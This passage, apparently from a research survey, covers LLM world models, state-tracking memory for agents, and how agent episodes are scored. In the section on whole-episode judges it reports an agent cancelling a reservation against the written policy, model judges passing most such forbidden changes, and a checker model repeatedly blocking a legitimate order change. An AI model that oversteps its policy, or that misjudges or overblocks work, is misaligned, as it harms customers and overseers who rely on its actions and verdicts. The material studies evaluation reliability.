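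With Trace2Env as the simulator, the agent made the same mistake at turn 17, but this time nothing happened. It checked its inventory, saw that it was still holding box 2, and tried another wording, which also failed. At turn 23 it asked for help and learned that the right command was "move". It then moved both boxes to the table, and the same commands worked in the real game.

### Success in the simulation and success in the game

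Long and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as world models for 100 ALFWorld tasks and a smaller set from ScienceWorld, a game of elementary science experiments. The replay column shows how often commands chosen in the model's simulation completed the task in the real game.

| Game and simulator | Real game | Simulation | Replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, direct prompting | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.032 |
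| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.914 |
| ScienceWorld, direct prompting | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.529 |
| ScienceWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.706 |

When a directly prompted model simulated the game, the agent succeeded more often than it did in the real game, but in ALFWorld almost none of that success carried over to the real game. A high score in a simulation can therefore be a sign of a problem with the simulation.

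The simulator may have made fewer errors than the 3% suggests. Almost every ALFWorld chore ends with the agent putting something down, so accepting one invalid command could be enough to ruin most replays. A replay also repeats a fixed list of commands, so it can't adjust when one fails. In the real game, an agent that reads "Nothing happens" can try something else, which helps explain how it succeeds 93% of the time.

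The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping a separate record, because Trace2Env had much better information about the game's commands. It used a worldbook built from 40 successful ALFWorld episodes, which direct prompting lacked. In a different test, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted what a computer terminal would display, and removing the state record lowered Trace2Env's score by only about one point out of 100. But that test supplied the real history before every prediction, so errors could not carry over between steps. Trace2Env cost about 19 cents per prediction on the terminal test, compared with 4 cents for direct prompting.

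### Three ways to calculate consistency

The *consistency ratio* in the table is the replay success rate divided by the success rate in the real game. For Trace2Env in ALFWorld, this is 85/93, or 0.914. Long and colleagues took the definition from Li and colleagues, whose trained Qwen2.5-7B simulator averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld across seven agents.

Other papers define the measure differently. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by several of the same researchers, describes it as the share of simulated successes that also succeed in the real environment. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the original ratio but prefer a *pairwise* version, the share of tasks solved in the real environment that are also solved in the replay. The published success rates are enough to calculate the possible range of each measure for Trace2Env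 in ALFWorld.

| Definition | Value |
|---|---|
| Replay successes / real successes | 0.914 |
| Simulated successes that also succeed in replay / all simulated successes | Between 0.83 and 0.97 |
| Tasks solved both in reality and in replay / real successes | Between 0.84 and 0.91 |

The original ratio can exceed 1. With a trained Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, GPT-4o mini completed 7.69% of ALFWorld tasks in the real game and 9.74% in replay, for a ratio of 1.27. The agent rarely succeeded, so a few extra successes changed the ratio a lot. A ratio above 1 doesn't mean the simulator is more accurate than one with a ratio of 1.

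The ratio can also be high when the agent succeeds on different tasks in the real environment and in replay. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as an agent in WebShop, a simulated online store, with a trained Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator. The agent completed 29 of 200 tasks in the real store and 24 in replay, which gives a ratio of 0.83. But it completed only 10 tasks in both, so the pairwise figure was 10/29, or 0.345.

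Online stores are hard to simulate partly because a model can't know what they have in stock. In the 2025 study by Li and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-7B simulator had an average consistency ratio of 0.67 in WebShop. When the simulation started with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o as the agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

### Judging a state by the actions it leads to

Checking whether a simulated state matches the real one word for word can be misleading. Suppose an agent is shopping for a particular shirt. One simulated page lists everything in the store except that shirt, while another leaves out several irrelevant products but includes the shirt. The first page matches more of the real text, but only the second lets the agent buy the shirt.

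Huang and colleagues tested several measures on this kind of error. A measure based on shared words gave 0.96 to pages without the target product and 0.80 to pages without irrelevant ones. GPT-4o, acting as a judge of the content, also preferred the wrong pages, by 0.82 to 0.47. The researchers argue that a simulated state should instead lead an agent to act as it would in the real state. In the ideal case,

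π(a | h, ŝ) = π(a | h, s) for every action a

Here π is the probability that the agent chooses action a, h is the history so far, s is the real state and ŝ is the simulated one. Most agents don't reveal all these probabilities, so Huang and colleagues use an approximation. They take the next action from a recording of real play, a\*, and have a fixed model, Qwen3-8B, calculate how likely that action is in each state:

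reward = −|ℓ(a\* | h, ŝ) − ℓ(a\* | h, s)|

The term ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the recorded action. The reward is highest, at zero, when the action is equally likely in both states. It falls if the simulation leaves out a reason for the action or makes the right action too obvious. On a scale from 0 to 1, pages without the target product scored 0.10 on this measure, and the harmless ones scored 0.76.

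Training the Qwen2.5-7B simulator with this reward raised pairwise consistency in WebShop from 0.345 to 0.483 for the Qwen3-8B agent and from 0.760 to 0.840 for GPT-4o. For GPT-5 it barely changed, going from 0.730 to 0.740. The clearest benefit was for weak agents in simulated TextWorld games. Qwen3-0.6B solved none of 200 tasks in the real games but appeared to solve 85 in the original simulation, so a simulator that is too lenient can make an incapable agent look fairly capable. The new training cut these false successes to 19.

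### What the agent's behavior can't reveal

A simulated state can lead to the right next action and still contain an error that matters later. If a player drops a sword by a river and walks north, the player's next move may be the same whether or not the simulator's state still includes the sword. Replaying the whole episode can expose the error, but only if the player comes back for the sword before the episode ends.

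The reward also depends on only one recorded action. Two states can make that action equally likely but give the other actions different probabilities. The results vary with the model used to calculate the probabilities. When Huang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with Ministral-3-8B as that model, the improvement for the Qwen3-8B agent disappeared, although GPT-5 did better than before, at 0.782.

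Agents can also succeed without knowing much about their surroundings, as Liu, Yuan and colleagues found by quizzing agents about TextWorld environments. The survey by Li and colleagues cites this result to argue that task success isn't sufficient evidence of a good world model. For example, an agent that never opens a cupboard will behave the same way whatever the simulator has put inside.

This is a particular problem when several people share a world. Suppose the keys should be in Ana's coat pocket, but the model running her and Ben's house no longer has them anywhere. Ben, who believes they are in the bowl, will look there and find it empty, just as he would if the model's record were correct. A test based on Ben's behavior up to that point would miss the error, which would appear only when Ana reached into her pocket. A behavioral test therefore has to include Ana, or someone has to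 check the record itself. WorldAgent-Benchmark checks the record, but only for events that its designers wrote down in advance.

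## Whether a separate record of the world helps

An agent that runs for hundreds of steps has to carry what it knows about the world from each step to the next, and it can do this in at least four ways. Suppose it opens drawer 1 and finds it empty, then finds scissors in drawer 2 and moves them to shelf 3.

| What the agent carries forward | The move in that form | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
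| Full transcript | "Opened drawer 1: empty. Opened drawer 2: scissors. Took scissors. Put scissors on shelf 3." | Nothing, but the model has to find these lines again and work out that the scissors have left drawer 2 |
| Prose summary | "The scissors are on shelf 3." | The empty drawer, so the agent may open it again when it needs tape |
| Table kept by the model | Scissors, shelf 3, step 4 | The empty drawer, unless the table also lists places searched |
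| State held by an outside program | The program changes the scissors' location and marks drawer 1 as searched | Anything the program has no field for, such as a wobbly shelf |

A table and a program can hold the same facts, but the model itself has to rewrite the table, while a program applies each change by fixed rules. None of the four records can include a move that the agent never learned about.

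### Memory as a filter

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) compared versions of all four in November. The test uses a log of permissions instead of a house. Each line may grant, withdraw or restore a computer service's permission to write to a resource, and the question is whether a particular service may write to a particular resource now. Some grants expire, and a junior office can't overrule a senior one. As with moving objects, later events replace earlier ones, and most lines are irrelevant to the question. Each log is paired with another that has the opposite answer and differs only in the order or one detail of the deciding events, so guessing scores 50%.

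Guo and Guo treat memory as a *filter*, a term from signal processing. A navigation system, for example, can update its estimate of a ship's position with each new reading and then discard the reading. In the same way, an agent's memory M after event t depends only on its previous memory and the new event O:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ)

The *rate* is the amount of information that memory can carry from one step to the next. It has to be large enough to distinguish any two states that could lead to different answers, now or later. For the 24 pairs of services and resources in the test, this requires about 110 bits without expiry dates and at most 281 with the dates used in the 256-event logs. A system with less memory than it needs will answer some question wrong on some log. Recording which of 25 receptacles in a house holds each of 20 objects takes 20 × log₂ 25, or about 93 bits, however many times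 the objects have moved.

A transcript contains everything, so a perfect reader would never need a separate record, however long the transcript grew. Guo and Guo say that none of their theorems limits a model that sees the whole transcript. Their prediction that explicit state eventually works better also depends on the measured result that real models read long transcripts less well than short ones.

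They model this decline simply, by giving each extra line a small chance of making the reader lose track of the relevant events. The reader's ability to tell the two answers apart then shrinks toward chance roughly in proportion to e^(−T/τ), where T is the number of lines. The fitted value of τ was 69 lines for Qwen2.5-7B and 108 for Qwen2.5-14B. The formula fitted phi-4 less well, because its performance leveled off above chance. If the state stays about the same size while the log grows, a reader that declines like this will eventually do better with the state than with the log.

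### How the crossover depends on the reader

Qwen2.5-14B answered 83% of questions correctly after 8 events and 48% after 256. When it received the correct current state instead of the 256-event log, it scored 85%.

Stronger reader models stay accurate over longer episodes. In the table, another model turns each log line into an update, and a program applies the updates to produce the state.

| Reader | Events | Reading the full log | Reading the state |
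|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 256 | 70% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 72% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 256 | 85% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,024 | 55% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 87% | 99% |

Guo and Guo define a reader's *operational horizon* as the shortest log length at which the reader scores at least ten percentage points higher with the state than with the log, with a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. By this definition, the horizon is at or below 256 events for the first three models and about 1,024 for gpt-oss-120b. The second figure is borderline. When they repeated the 1,024-event test with a different random seed, gpt-oss-120b scored 90% with the log, and the state's average lead across the two runs was exactly ten points. In a second test, about whether shipments may leave a dock, gpt-oss-120b scored 98% with 256-event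 logs, the same as with the state, but 72% with 1,024-event logs, compared with 100% with the state.

A full context window can't explain the decline, because even the longest permission logs took up only 23,000 to 27,500 tokens. Repeated changes to the same permission can't explain it either, at least in the range tested. Raising their number from 3 to 17 had no detectable effect on Qwen2.5-7B or 14B, while adding events about other permissions, or more filler, clearly hurt both. This is evidence that, in a long log, the number of unrelated events matters more than the number of times the keys have moved. Rival statements do still interfere, since when the model saw only the last few events about one permission, it made more errors with four of them than with two.

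Household episodes are usually much shorter, and there a record seems mainly to save tokens. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and improve small Python programs that replace an agent's history with a short state in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. After each step, the program updates the state using the last action and the new observation, and the agent sees only the updated state. The researchers favored programs that shortened the agent's input while keeping its success rate close to the original. The best ones cut the input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. Success changed by +1.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3, so there was no clear gain or loss. The belief record that Kumar and colleagues built did improve results in these games, but it also included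 information about where the game could put things.

### Who keeps the record

How an agent maintains its record matters a great deal. The table shows results after 256 events for two models that Guo and Guo tested with many kinds of memory.

| What the model answers from | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | 64% | 73% |
| Prose summary that the model updates | 53% | Not tested |
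| List of current facts that the model rewrites every 16 events | 50% | 60% |
| Table that the model rewrites from correctly parsed events | 59% | 58% |
| Table kept by code, with the model writing each new value (better of two versions) | 70% | 61% |
| State kept by code that applies the rules | 80% | 84% |

The model did worst when it had to maintain the record alone. Only 8 of Qwen2.5-14B's 80 final lists of current facts mentioned the permission in question, even though the lists used an average of just 171 of the 256 tokens allowed. The instructions told the model to drop facts that later events had replaced, but it also dropped facts it judged inactive and could not recover them later.

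Yet when Guo and Guo had the same model convert each line into a structured update, it got 35,743 of 35,744 right. The model could therefore interpret individual events but couldn't reliably apply hundreds of them to its own record. An outside program helped in this test because it took over applying the updates.

Searching the log for relevant lines is another option, but a search by similarity can easily miss the line that matters. Suppose grants and withdrawals of one permission alternate m times, and the memory returns b lines chosen without regard to their order. Guo and Guo prove that even a perfect reader will then be wrong at least this often on average:

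½ − b/(m − 1)

With 33 changes and four lines, the limit is 37.5%. Showing the time of each line doesn't remove this limit, because the last change is probably not among the four lines. Mem0, the memory system that also did poorly on the coffee-timer question in WorldLines, scored 46% with Qwen2.5-14B and 55% with phi-4.

A better search nearly removed the need for a separate state. Guo and Guo gave the models every line that could affect the permission in question, about three lines per question, in time order. Qwen2.5-14B scored 78% and phi-4 89%, about as well as with the program's state. But on logs of 64 events, phi-4 scored 61% with this search, 31 points lower than with the state. The program's advantage therefore comes largely from selecting the right facts, which a search can also do if it is designed around what the answer depends on. In WorldLines, ObsMem's performance also fell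 the most when the researchers removed the step that selects evidence.

### Does the record have to be free of errors?

A parser that makes one mistake in 35,744 lines is unusual, so Guo and Guo also built the state with smaller models from the same family. They used code to answer the questions from the resulting state to rule out reading errors.

| Size of the parsing model | Lines parsed correctly | Wrong answers after 256 events |
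|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 27% | 24% |
| 1.5 billion | 76% | 33% |
| 3 billion | 93% | 9% |
| 14 billion | 99.99% | 2% |

The record still worked well when the parser misread 7% of lines, so it doesn't have to be free of errors. The kind of error matters more than the number. The 1.5-billion-parameter model parsed far more lines correctly than the smallest model but still produced more wrong answers. Both models misread almost every grant in the same way. Replacing each misreading with what it usually stood for in practice logs cut their wrong answers to 9%, but the smallest model lost this gain when the test used unfamiliar wording.

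If the record wrongly puts the scissors in the attic, the next correctly recorded move of the scissors will fix the error. But an agent can also record a move under the wrong object, as when someone moves one mug and the agent updates the entry for another. Every event involving another object is therefore a chance to overwrite a correct entry. Suppose a parser wrongly assigns 1% of events about other permissions to the permission being tracked, and 100 events about other permissions follow its last real change. If the misassigned events are equally likely to be grants and withdrawals, the record will be wrong about that permission at least about 32% of the time.

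Misjudging authority also causes lasting errors. If the parser records a junior office's withdrawal as a senior one's, the withdrawal wrongly takes effect, and later junior decisions can't reverse it. In a simulation in which the parser got the rank wrong 6% of the time and made some other errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 24% with 2 overruled junior decisions to 70% with 32. A household record that gives some residents' reports more weight than others' could have the same problem.

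### Summaries, symbols and maps

The permission test gave the state in plain English sentences. *State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) varied the form of the state in three games while keeping the models the same. The games were the Tower of Hanoi with three disks; Messenger, in which the player collects and delivers a message while avoiding an enemy; and BabyAI's small grid. The study tested eight open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

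In the first comparison, the model worked from a summary of about 25 tokens instead of the full history, and updated the summary at every step. The table shows scores for four of the models, where the best possible score is 1.

| Model | Hanoi, full history | Hanoi, summary | Messenger, full history | Messenger, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
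| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Summaries suited Hanoi because a player needs only the current position of the disks. Messenger also requires distances and directions, which models often left out of their summaries. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, wrote that some characters were "nearby" without recording where. In a BabyAI task about opening doors, Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.40 with a summary. Only large differences are informative, because in another of the study's experiments Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.65 on Hanoi with what appears to be the same setup that gave 0.98 here.

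Wong and colleagues also replaced the model's summary of the Hanoi position with a correct one from the game's records. DeepSeek-R1-14B improved from 0.49 to 0.57, so its own summaries had been hurting its performance. The smallest model, LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B, fell from 0.16 to zero, evidently because it couldn't act on a compact summary even when the summary was correct.

Presenting the state in symbols instead of prose sometimes lowered scores. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.67 to 0.27 when the Hanoi position was given as a dictionary, a common data format in programming, and to 0.22 when it was given as a matrix. With the matrix, models sometimes treated the −1 that marks an empty space as a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.33 to 0.45 with the dictionary, which Wong and colleagues attribute to training on code, but the gain was not statistically significant. The only significant gain from added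 structure was in Messenger, where adding the player's coordinates to the prose raised DeepSeek-R1-14B from 0.58 to 0.75.

These results fit those from StateBench, where small models read prose better than spreadsheet edits. Guo and Guo found a similar effect with a compact code that nearly halved the length of each fact. Even when the whole state fit in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B scored 71% to 85% with the code and 86% to 98% with plain English. A program can still store the state in any form if it shows the model a version the model reads well.

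Drawing a map helped some models, but apparently not because of the information in it. Wong and colleagues asked models to draw a text map as they reasoned through a BabyAI task about picking up objects. Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 0.10 to 1.00, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 0.24 to 0.68. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given a correct map instead, it scored only 0.16. The researchers think that drawing the map makes the model work out where things are, though the supplied map may also have helped less because its layout was unfamiliar. On a simpler navigation task, drawing a map lowered the same model's score from 0.96 to 0.60. Adding images gave mixed results.

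### Compiling written rules into a program

A program that keeps the state also needs rules for changing it. Alaswad and colleagues had a language model translate the written rules of their game, FLUX, into Python. The game starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in a row. Two players, the Shrinker and the Amplifier, take turns doubling a number or halving it, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total exceeds 20. After 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier does.

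The researchers then trained a conventional learning agent on 30,000 games in this program and had it play 600 games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models were already old when the paper came out in May 2026. The trained agent won 79.0% of the games and the language models won 11.3%. The researchers counted the remaining 9.7% as invalid moves.

This is a weak test of state tracking, although Alaswad and colleagues present it as illustrating the value of explicit state. The language models saw the current board at every turn, so they didn't have to remember it. They also had no practice games, while their opponent had thousands. Another result in the paper suggests that the models' main problem was choosing moves. A simple hand-written strategy that looked one move ahead, without using the compiled program, won all 1,000 games as the Amplifier against the trained agent.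 The language models won only 10% to 16% of their games in that role.

The experiment shows that a model can turn a short set of rules into a working program. More complicated rules are harder. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never learned to handle the ranks of different offices in the permission test. Claude Opus 5.5 got them right from the written policy alone, but its program disagreed with the official one on 257 of 2,000 logs, all because it was unclear whether reconfirming a withdrawn permission restores it. Once Guo and Guo settled that point, the two programs agreed on every log.

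An agent can also learn rules from its mistakes. In *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) had an agent predict the result of each action and write down a rule when its prediction was wrong, such as that it must walk to a shelf before putting something there. The agent also saved outlines of successful episodes. With GPT-4.1-mini, the method raised the share of completed chores from 41.2% to 49.2% in one simulated home and from 41.6% to 50.8% in another. Such a rule stays true when someone moves a mug, so it is less likely to go out of date than a list of locations.

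### The case against separate records

A wrong entry in a separate record, like one in an agent's notes during a long game, can remain after the evidence against it is gone. In the BabyAI games, weaker models sometimes wrote in their summaries that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, then stopped early because they thought they had finished. Keeping the transcript in the prompt to guard against such errors can lower accuracy. When Guo and Guo showed Qwen2.5-14B the full log alongside the correct state, its accuracy fell from 85% to 67%. It may be better to keep the original evidence outside the prompt until the agent needs it. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, linking each entry in its record to the raw observations behind it.

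Fixed fields are also a problem when something unexpected happens. Every event in the permission logs fitted the program's categories, and no line referred to another. In a house, though, someone might say "put it back where it was", which a parser that reads one line at a time can't resolve. They might also mention that a drawer sticks, which a table of locations has no field for.

Even a correct record can become too long for a model to read reliably. In the shipment test, the record listed every shipment and reached about 1,000 tokens after 256 events. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in reading it fell from 80% at 64 events to 64% at 256. A system tracking hundreds of objects in a house would need some way to show the model only the relevant ones.

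Keeping the record up to date also takes many tokens, because the parser has to process every event, including those nobody asks about. For a 256-event log, parsing took about 117,000 tokens, or 12,000 when the system could reuse the repeated instructions. A model then needed about 740 tokens to read the state, compared with 7,000 for the log. The record therefore saves tokens overall only after about 19 questions, or 2 with reuse. An agent that consults its memory at every step would soon reach that point, but for a single question, reading the log uses fewer tokens.

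Stronger models may not need a record until much later in an episode. At 256 events, a record raised gpt-oss-120b's score by only four points, and Guo and Guo didn't test any proprietary frontier model as a reader. Household moves are also simpler than permissions, since the latest move normally settles where an object is, whoever made it. The frontier models in StateBench did well on changes of this kind, so they can probably keep track of where the scissors are for longer than they can keep track of a permission. They could also write a program to track objects when they need one, which the readers in the permission test couldn't do.

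## How episodes are scored, and what prose and structured references change

Two kinds of reference affect how an agent's answers are scored. An *object reference* is a phrase or identifier that picks out an object, such as "the mug by the sink" or mug_2. A *reference answer* is the record of what is correct, which a person, program or model uses to score the output. Either can be written in prose or in a structured form.

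### Which mug?

Suppose a kitchen has two white mugs, one on a shelf and one by the sink. Someone asks where the white mug is, and the agent answers "on the shelf". That is true of only one mug, and the answer doesn't show which one the agent meant, so there is no fair way to score it.

Descriptions also go out of date. If Ana carries the mug from the sink to the table, "the mug by the sink" no longer refers to anything. The identifier mug_2 refers to the same mug after any number of moves, so a program can compare the location the agent gives for mug_2 with the simulator's.

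However, identifiers mean the agent doesn't have to recognize each mug when it sees it again. An agent that has to number the mugs itself might number them in the opposite order from the simulator. A strict comparison would then mark both locations wrong, even though the agent knows where each mug is. A fairer program would try every way of pairing the two sets of labels and keep the one that scores highest. It would have to use the same pairing for the whole episode, or it would miss the mistake if the agent confused the mugs halfway through.

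WorldLines, the test based on several days of household life, uses both forms. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the questions to use display names in each question and reference answer, and raw identifiers only in the list of supporting events. The judge's prompt doesn't include that list, so the judge couldn't use identifiers to distinguish two objects that shared a display name.

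### Writing down the right answer

For the episode with Ana, Ben and the keys, a prose reference answer might be "The keys are in a coat pocket. Ana moved them there from the bowl where Ben had seen them." A structured one would list each location separately.

| Object | Location | From step | How the agent could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys_1 | table_1 | 1 | Direct sight |
| keys_1 | drawer_2 | 2 | Its own action |
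| keys_1 | bowl_1 | 4 | Ben's report at step 6 |
| keys_1 | coat_pocket_1 | 7 | It couldn't |

The prose is quicker to write and could include everything in the table, but a writer can easily leave out the source of a fact. In a table, the empty cell would be obvious. The last column matters most here because it shows that the agent had no way to learn the correct location.

### Five ways to score the keys

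Suppose three agents go through this episode and give different answers. One says the keys are probably in the bowl, because Ben saw them there. Another says they are in the coat pocket, which is a guess. The third says they are in drawer 2, although it has seen that the drawer is empty. The table shows how five methods would score these answers. The entries for the model judge are what a careful judge should conclude, not measured results.

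| Scoring method | "Probably the bowl. Ben saw them there." | "The coat pocket." | "Drawer 2." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the location with the final state | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Require an exact match on object, location, time and source | Wrong | Wrong, because it gives no time or source | Wrong |
| Model judge with the prose reference | Wrong, or partly right for mentioning Ben and the bowl | Right | Wrong |
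| Same judge with the structured reference | Wrong location, but a genuine source | Right location, but no source | Wrong location, out of date since step 4 |
| Check whether the belief fits the evidence | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Only the last method gives full marks to the agent that tracked the keys as well as possible. If the simulator records who saw each event, a program can apply this method by working out the answer from the events the agent could have known about. The TextWorld quiz that accepted "N/A" for the contents of an unopened chest used a simple version of this method.

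The final state is more useful for scoring when the agent has to do something. If Ben asks for the keys and the agent finds the bowl empty, searches the house and brings them to him, it has succeeded, whatever it believed at the start. An agent that only answers a question doesn't change where the keys are, so a program has to score the answer instead.

### Does the form of the reference change a judge's verdict?

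No published experiment seems to have had the same judge score the same answers against the same facts, written once as prose and once as fields. In WorldLines, the judge receives a prose answer, acceptable paraphrases and a list of essential facts together, so we can't tell from its results which of them helped. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared judging with and without a reference, and found that average agreement between pairs of 11 open models rose from 76.6% without one to 81.4% with one.

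The closest experiment kept the reference in prose but changed how the judge used it. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked models whether a reference supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. One set of questions came from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions whose references cover several correct answers. Half the answers to be judged were copies of the reference, and half contained only part of it. The table shows how often each judge chose the intended label.

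| Judge | Gives one overall verdict | First lists the claims in the answer | First lists the claims in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

A judge that lists the claims in an incomplete answer can mark them all correct and miss what the answer left out. Listing the claims in the reference instead reveals these omissions, and it used only 28% to 29% more tokens than giving an overall verdict.

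The ranking reversed under a looser standard. Zhang also labeled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete. One gave the date the 13th Amendment was ratified but not when it was passed, which the reference also covered. The judges that listed the reference's claims matched 50 to 52 of these labels, and those that listed the answer's claims matched 54 or 55. These differences are small and depend on one person's labels, but they show that stricter judges are not always more accurate.

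A structured reference for the keys would probably have a similar effect, because it gives the judge a list of things to check. This would help if the question asked where the keys were and how the agent knew. But if it asked only for the location, a judge might wrongly mark down an answer for not saying how the agent knew.

### Judges of short answers

In WorldLines, GPT-4o agreed with the human majority on 87.5% of only 80 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 93%. The five people who scored those answers for Zhang and colleagues had a kappa of 0.71, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison with GPT-4o also merged the four possible scores into three categories, which hides some disagreements.

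Other checks on short answers gave similar or better results. In *EvalMem* (2026), a test of memory systems, GPT-5 mini as the judge agreed with people on 96.7% of answers, with a kappa of 0.91. There were only four disagreements. One kind involved long answers that gave the correct value along with outdated details. This is worrying for a test of moving objects, because an agent can name several locations and leave the judge to pick one.

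Partial credit is harder to judge. *A-TMA* (2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B's grades with a human annotator's on 100 answers. The two agreed on 80% of answers when the options were correct, partly correct and incorrect, and on 93% when partly correct answers were counted as correct.

The judge's instructions also affect the score. LoCoMo is a widely used test of memory for long conversations, and *ERSkill* (2026) reprints a prompt for judging its answers. Under this prompt, the judge should be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". Taken literally, this would make "drawer 2" a correct answer about the keys even if they were in another drawer.

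Even a perfect judge can score an answer incorrectly if the reference answer is wrong. For *LazyMem* (2026), three experts checked the judge's labels on 314 LoCoMo questions and found that 19 of the reference answers (6%) were wrong, including some that named the wrong person or date. A program that computes the answer from a simulator's records can avoid this kind of error, as long as the program is correct.

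### Judges of whole episodes

Judging an entire episode is much harder. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, where an agent handles airline or retail customers' requests by following a written policy and changing a database. The agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini also judged each episode from its transcript, without the policy or the correct final state.

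The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored the same episode twice, but it agreed with a comparison of the final database against the correct one only 56.2% of the time. Of the 1,007 episodes that failed this comparison, the judge passed 929. In one of those 929, the agent canceled a reservation at the customer's request even though the policy didn't allow it, and the conversation ended politely.

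Two people then labeled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic scores. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 in which it had done everything correctly. The table shows how the judges did on these episodes when they could read the whole transcript. The last row shows the results of a simple program that checks only whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one.

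| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct episodes failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Final-state comparison | 0 | 9 |
| Simple program | 0 | 2 |

The strongest judge was better than the others but still passed more than half of the forbidden changes. Giving it the policy made it too strict instead of more accurate. The simple program did well on these two groups, but it can't tell whether a change had the right content. It caught only 24 of the 53 episodes in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong, while the final-state comparison caught 40.

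Length doesn't explain the judges' errors. In the main experiment, Im shortened any transcript longer than 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens. Restoring the missing text in the labeled episodes barely changed the results. But the transcripts were short compared with several days of household history, so these results don't show how judges would do on much longer records.

Shortening a record can still cause mistakes in particular cases. In another part of the study, a model checked each proposed change before the agent made it, but it was given only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode it rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which was in the record at character 950.

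People don't always agree about whole episodes either. The two annotators agreed 74.2% of the time on whether the agent had followed the policy, with a kappa of only 0.31, even after meeting to clarify the criteria. Smaller questions may be easier to agree on. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), people labeled each step of long computer tasks, marking which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether it made progress, with kappas from 0.85 to 0.99. The two studies used different tasks, so the size of the questions may not explain the whole gap.

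### Using a model to work out the final state

Comparing final states requires a simulator that stores them, and building one can take a lot of work. AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) propose having a model infer the state instead, and they call the inferred state a *proxy state*.

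Each scenario specifies the customer's goal, the starting facts, the expected final state and the expected behavior. After every tool call, a model called the state tracker writes out the current state in structured form. It works from the full history instead of updating its last answer, so that errors don't build up. For example, if a customer adds $100 to an account, the tracker raises the balance only if the tool reported success. At the end, a judge compares the tracker's final state and the conversation with the scenario.

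The evidence for its accuracy is encouraging but limited. Three annotators checked 50 of the tracker's states and found 92% correct, with a kappa of 0.86 among them. Two experts and the judge all agreed on whether the agent had achieved the goal in 82.7% of 50 conversations. The abstract reports more than 90% agreement between people and the judge, which may refer to a less strict measure. It is unclear how Chuang and colleagues calculated the 82.7%, because that share of 50 isn't a whole number.

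Changing the judge lowered all five agents' scores but did not change their ranking. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 completed 85.8% of the tasks in the original setup, where GPT-5 models ran the simulation and judged the results, and 75.8% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. Comparing agents under one judge is therefore safer than comparing scores from different judges.

This method suits worlds that change only through actions in the transcript. In the keys episode, a tracker that read only the agent's transcript would record the keys as being in the bowl, because the transcript doesn't include Ana's last move. It could reconstruct a reasonable belief but not the true state. To record that the keys are in the coat pocket, it would need the full list of events, and a short program could work out the location from that list without a model.

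### Stories without an answer key

An open-ended story has no correct final state to infer. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WSE-bench, in which a model continues a story step by step while a program chooses what the player tries to do. The reference is the *canon*, meaning the starting world and everything the story has established since, much of which comes from the model being tested.

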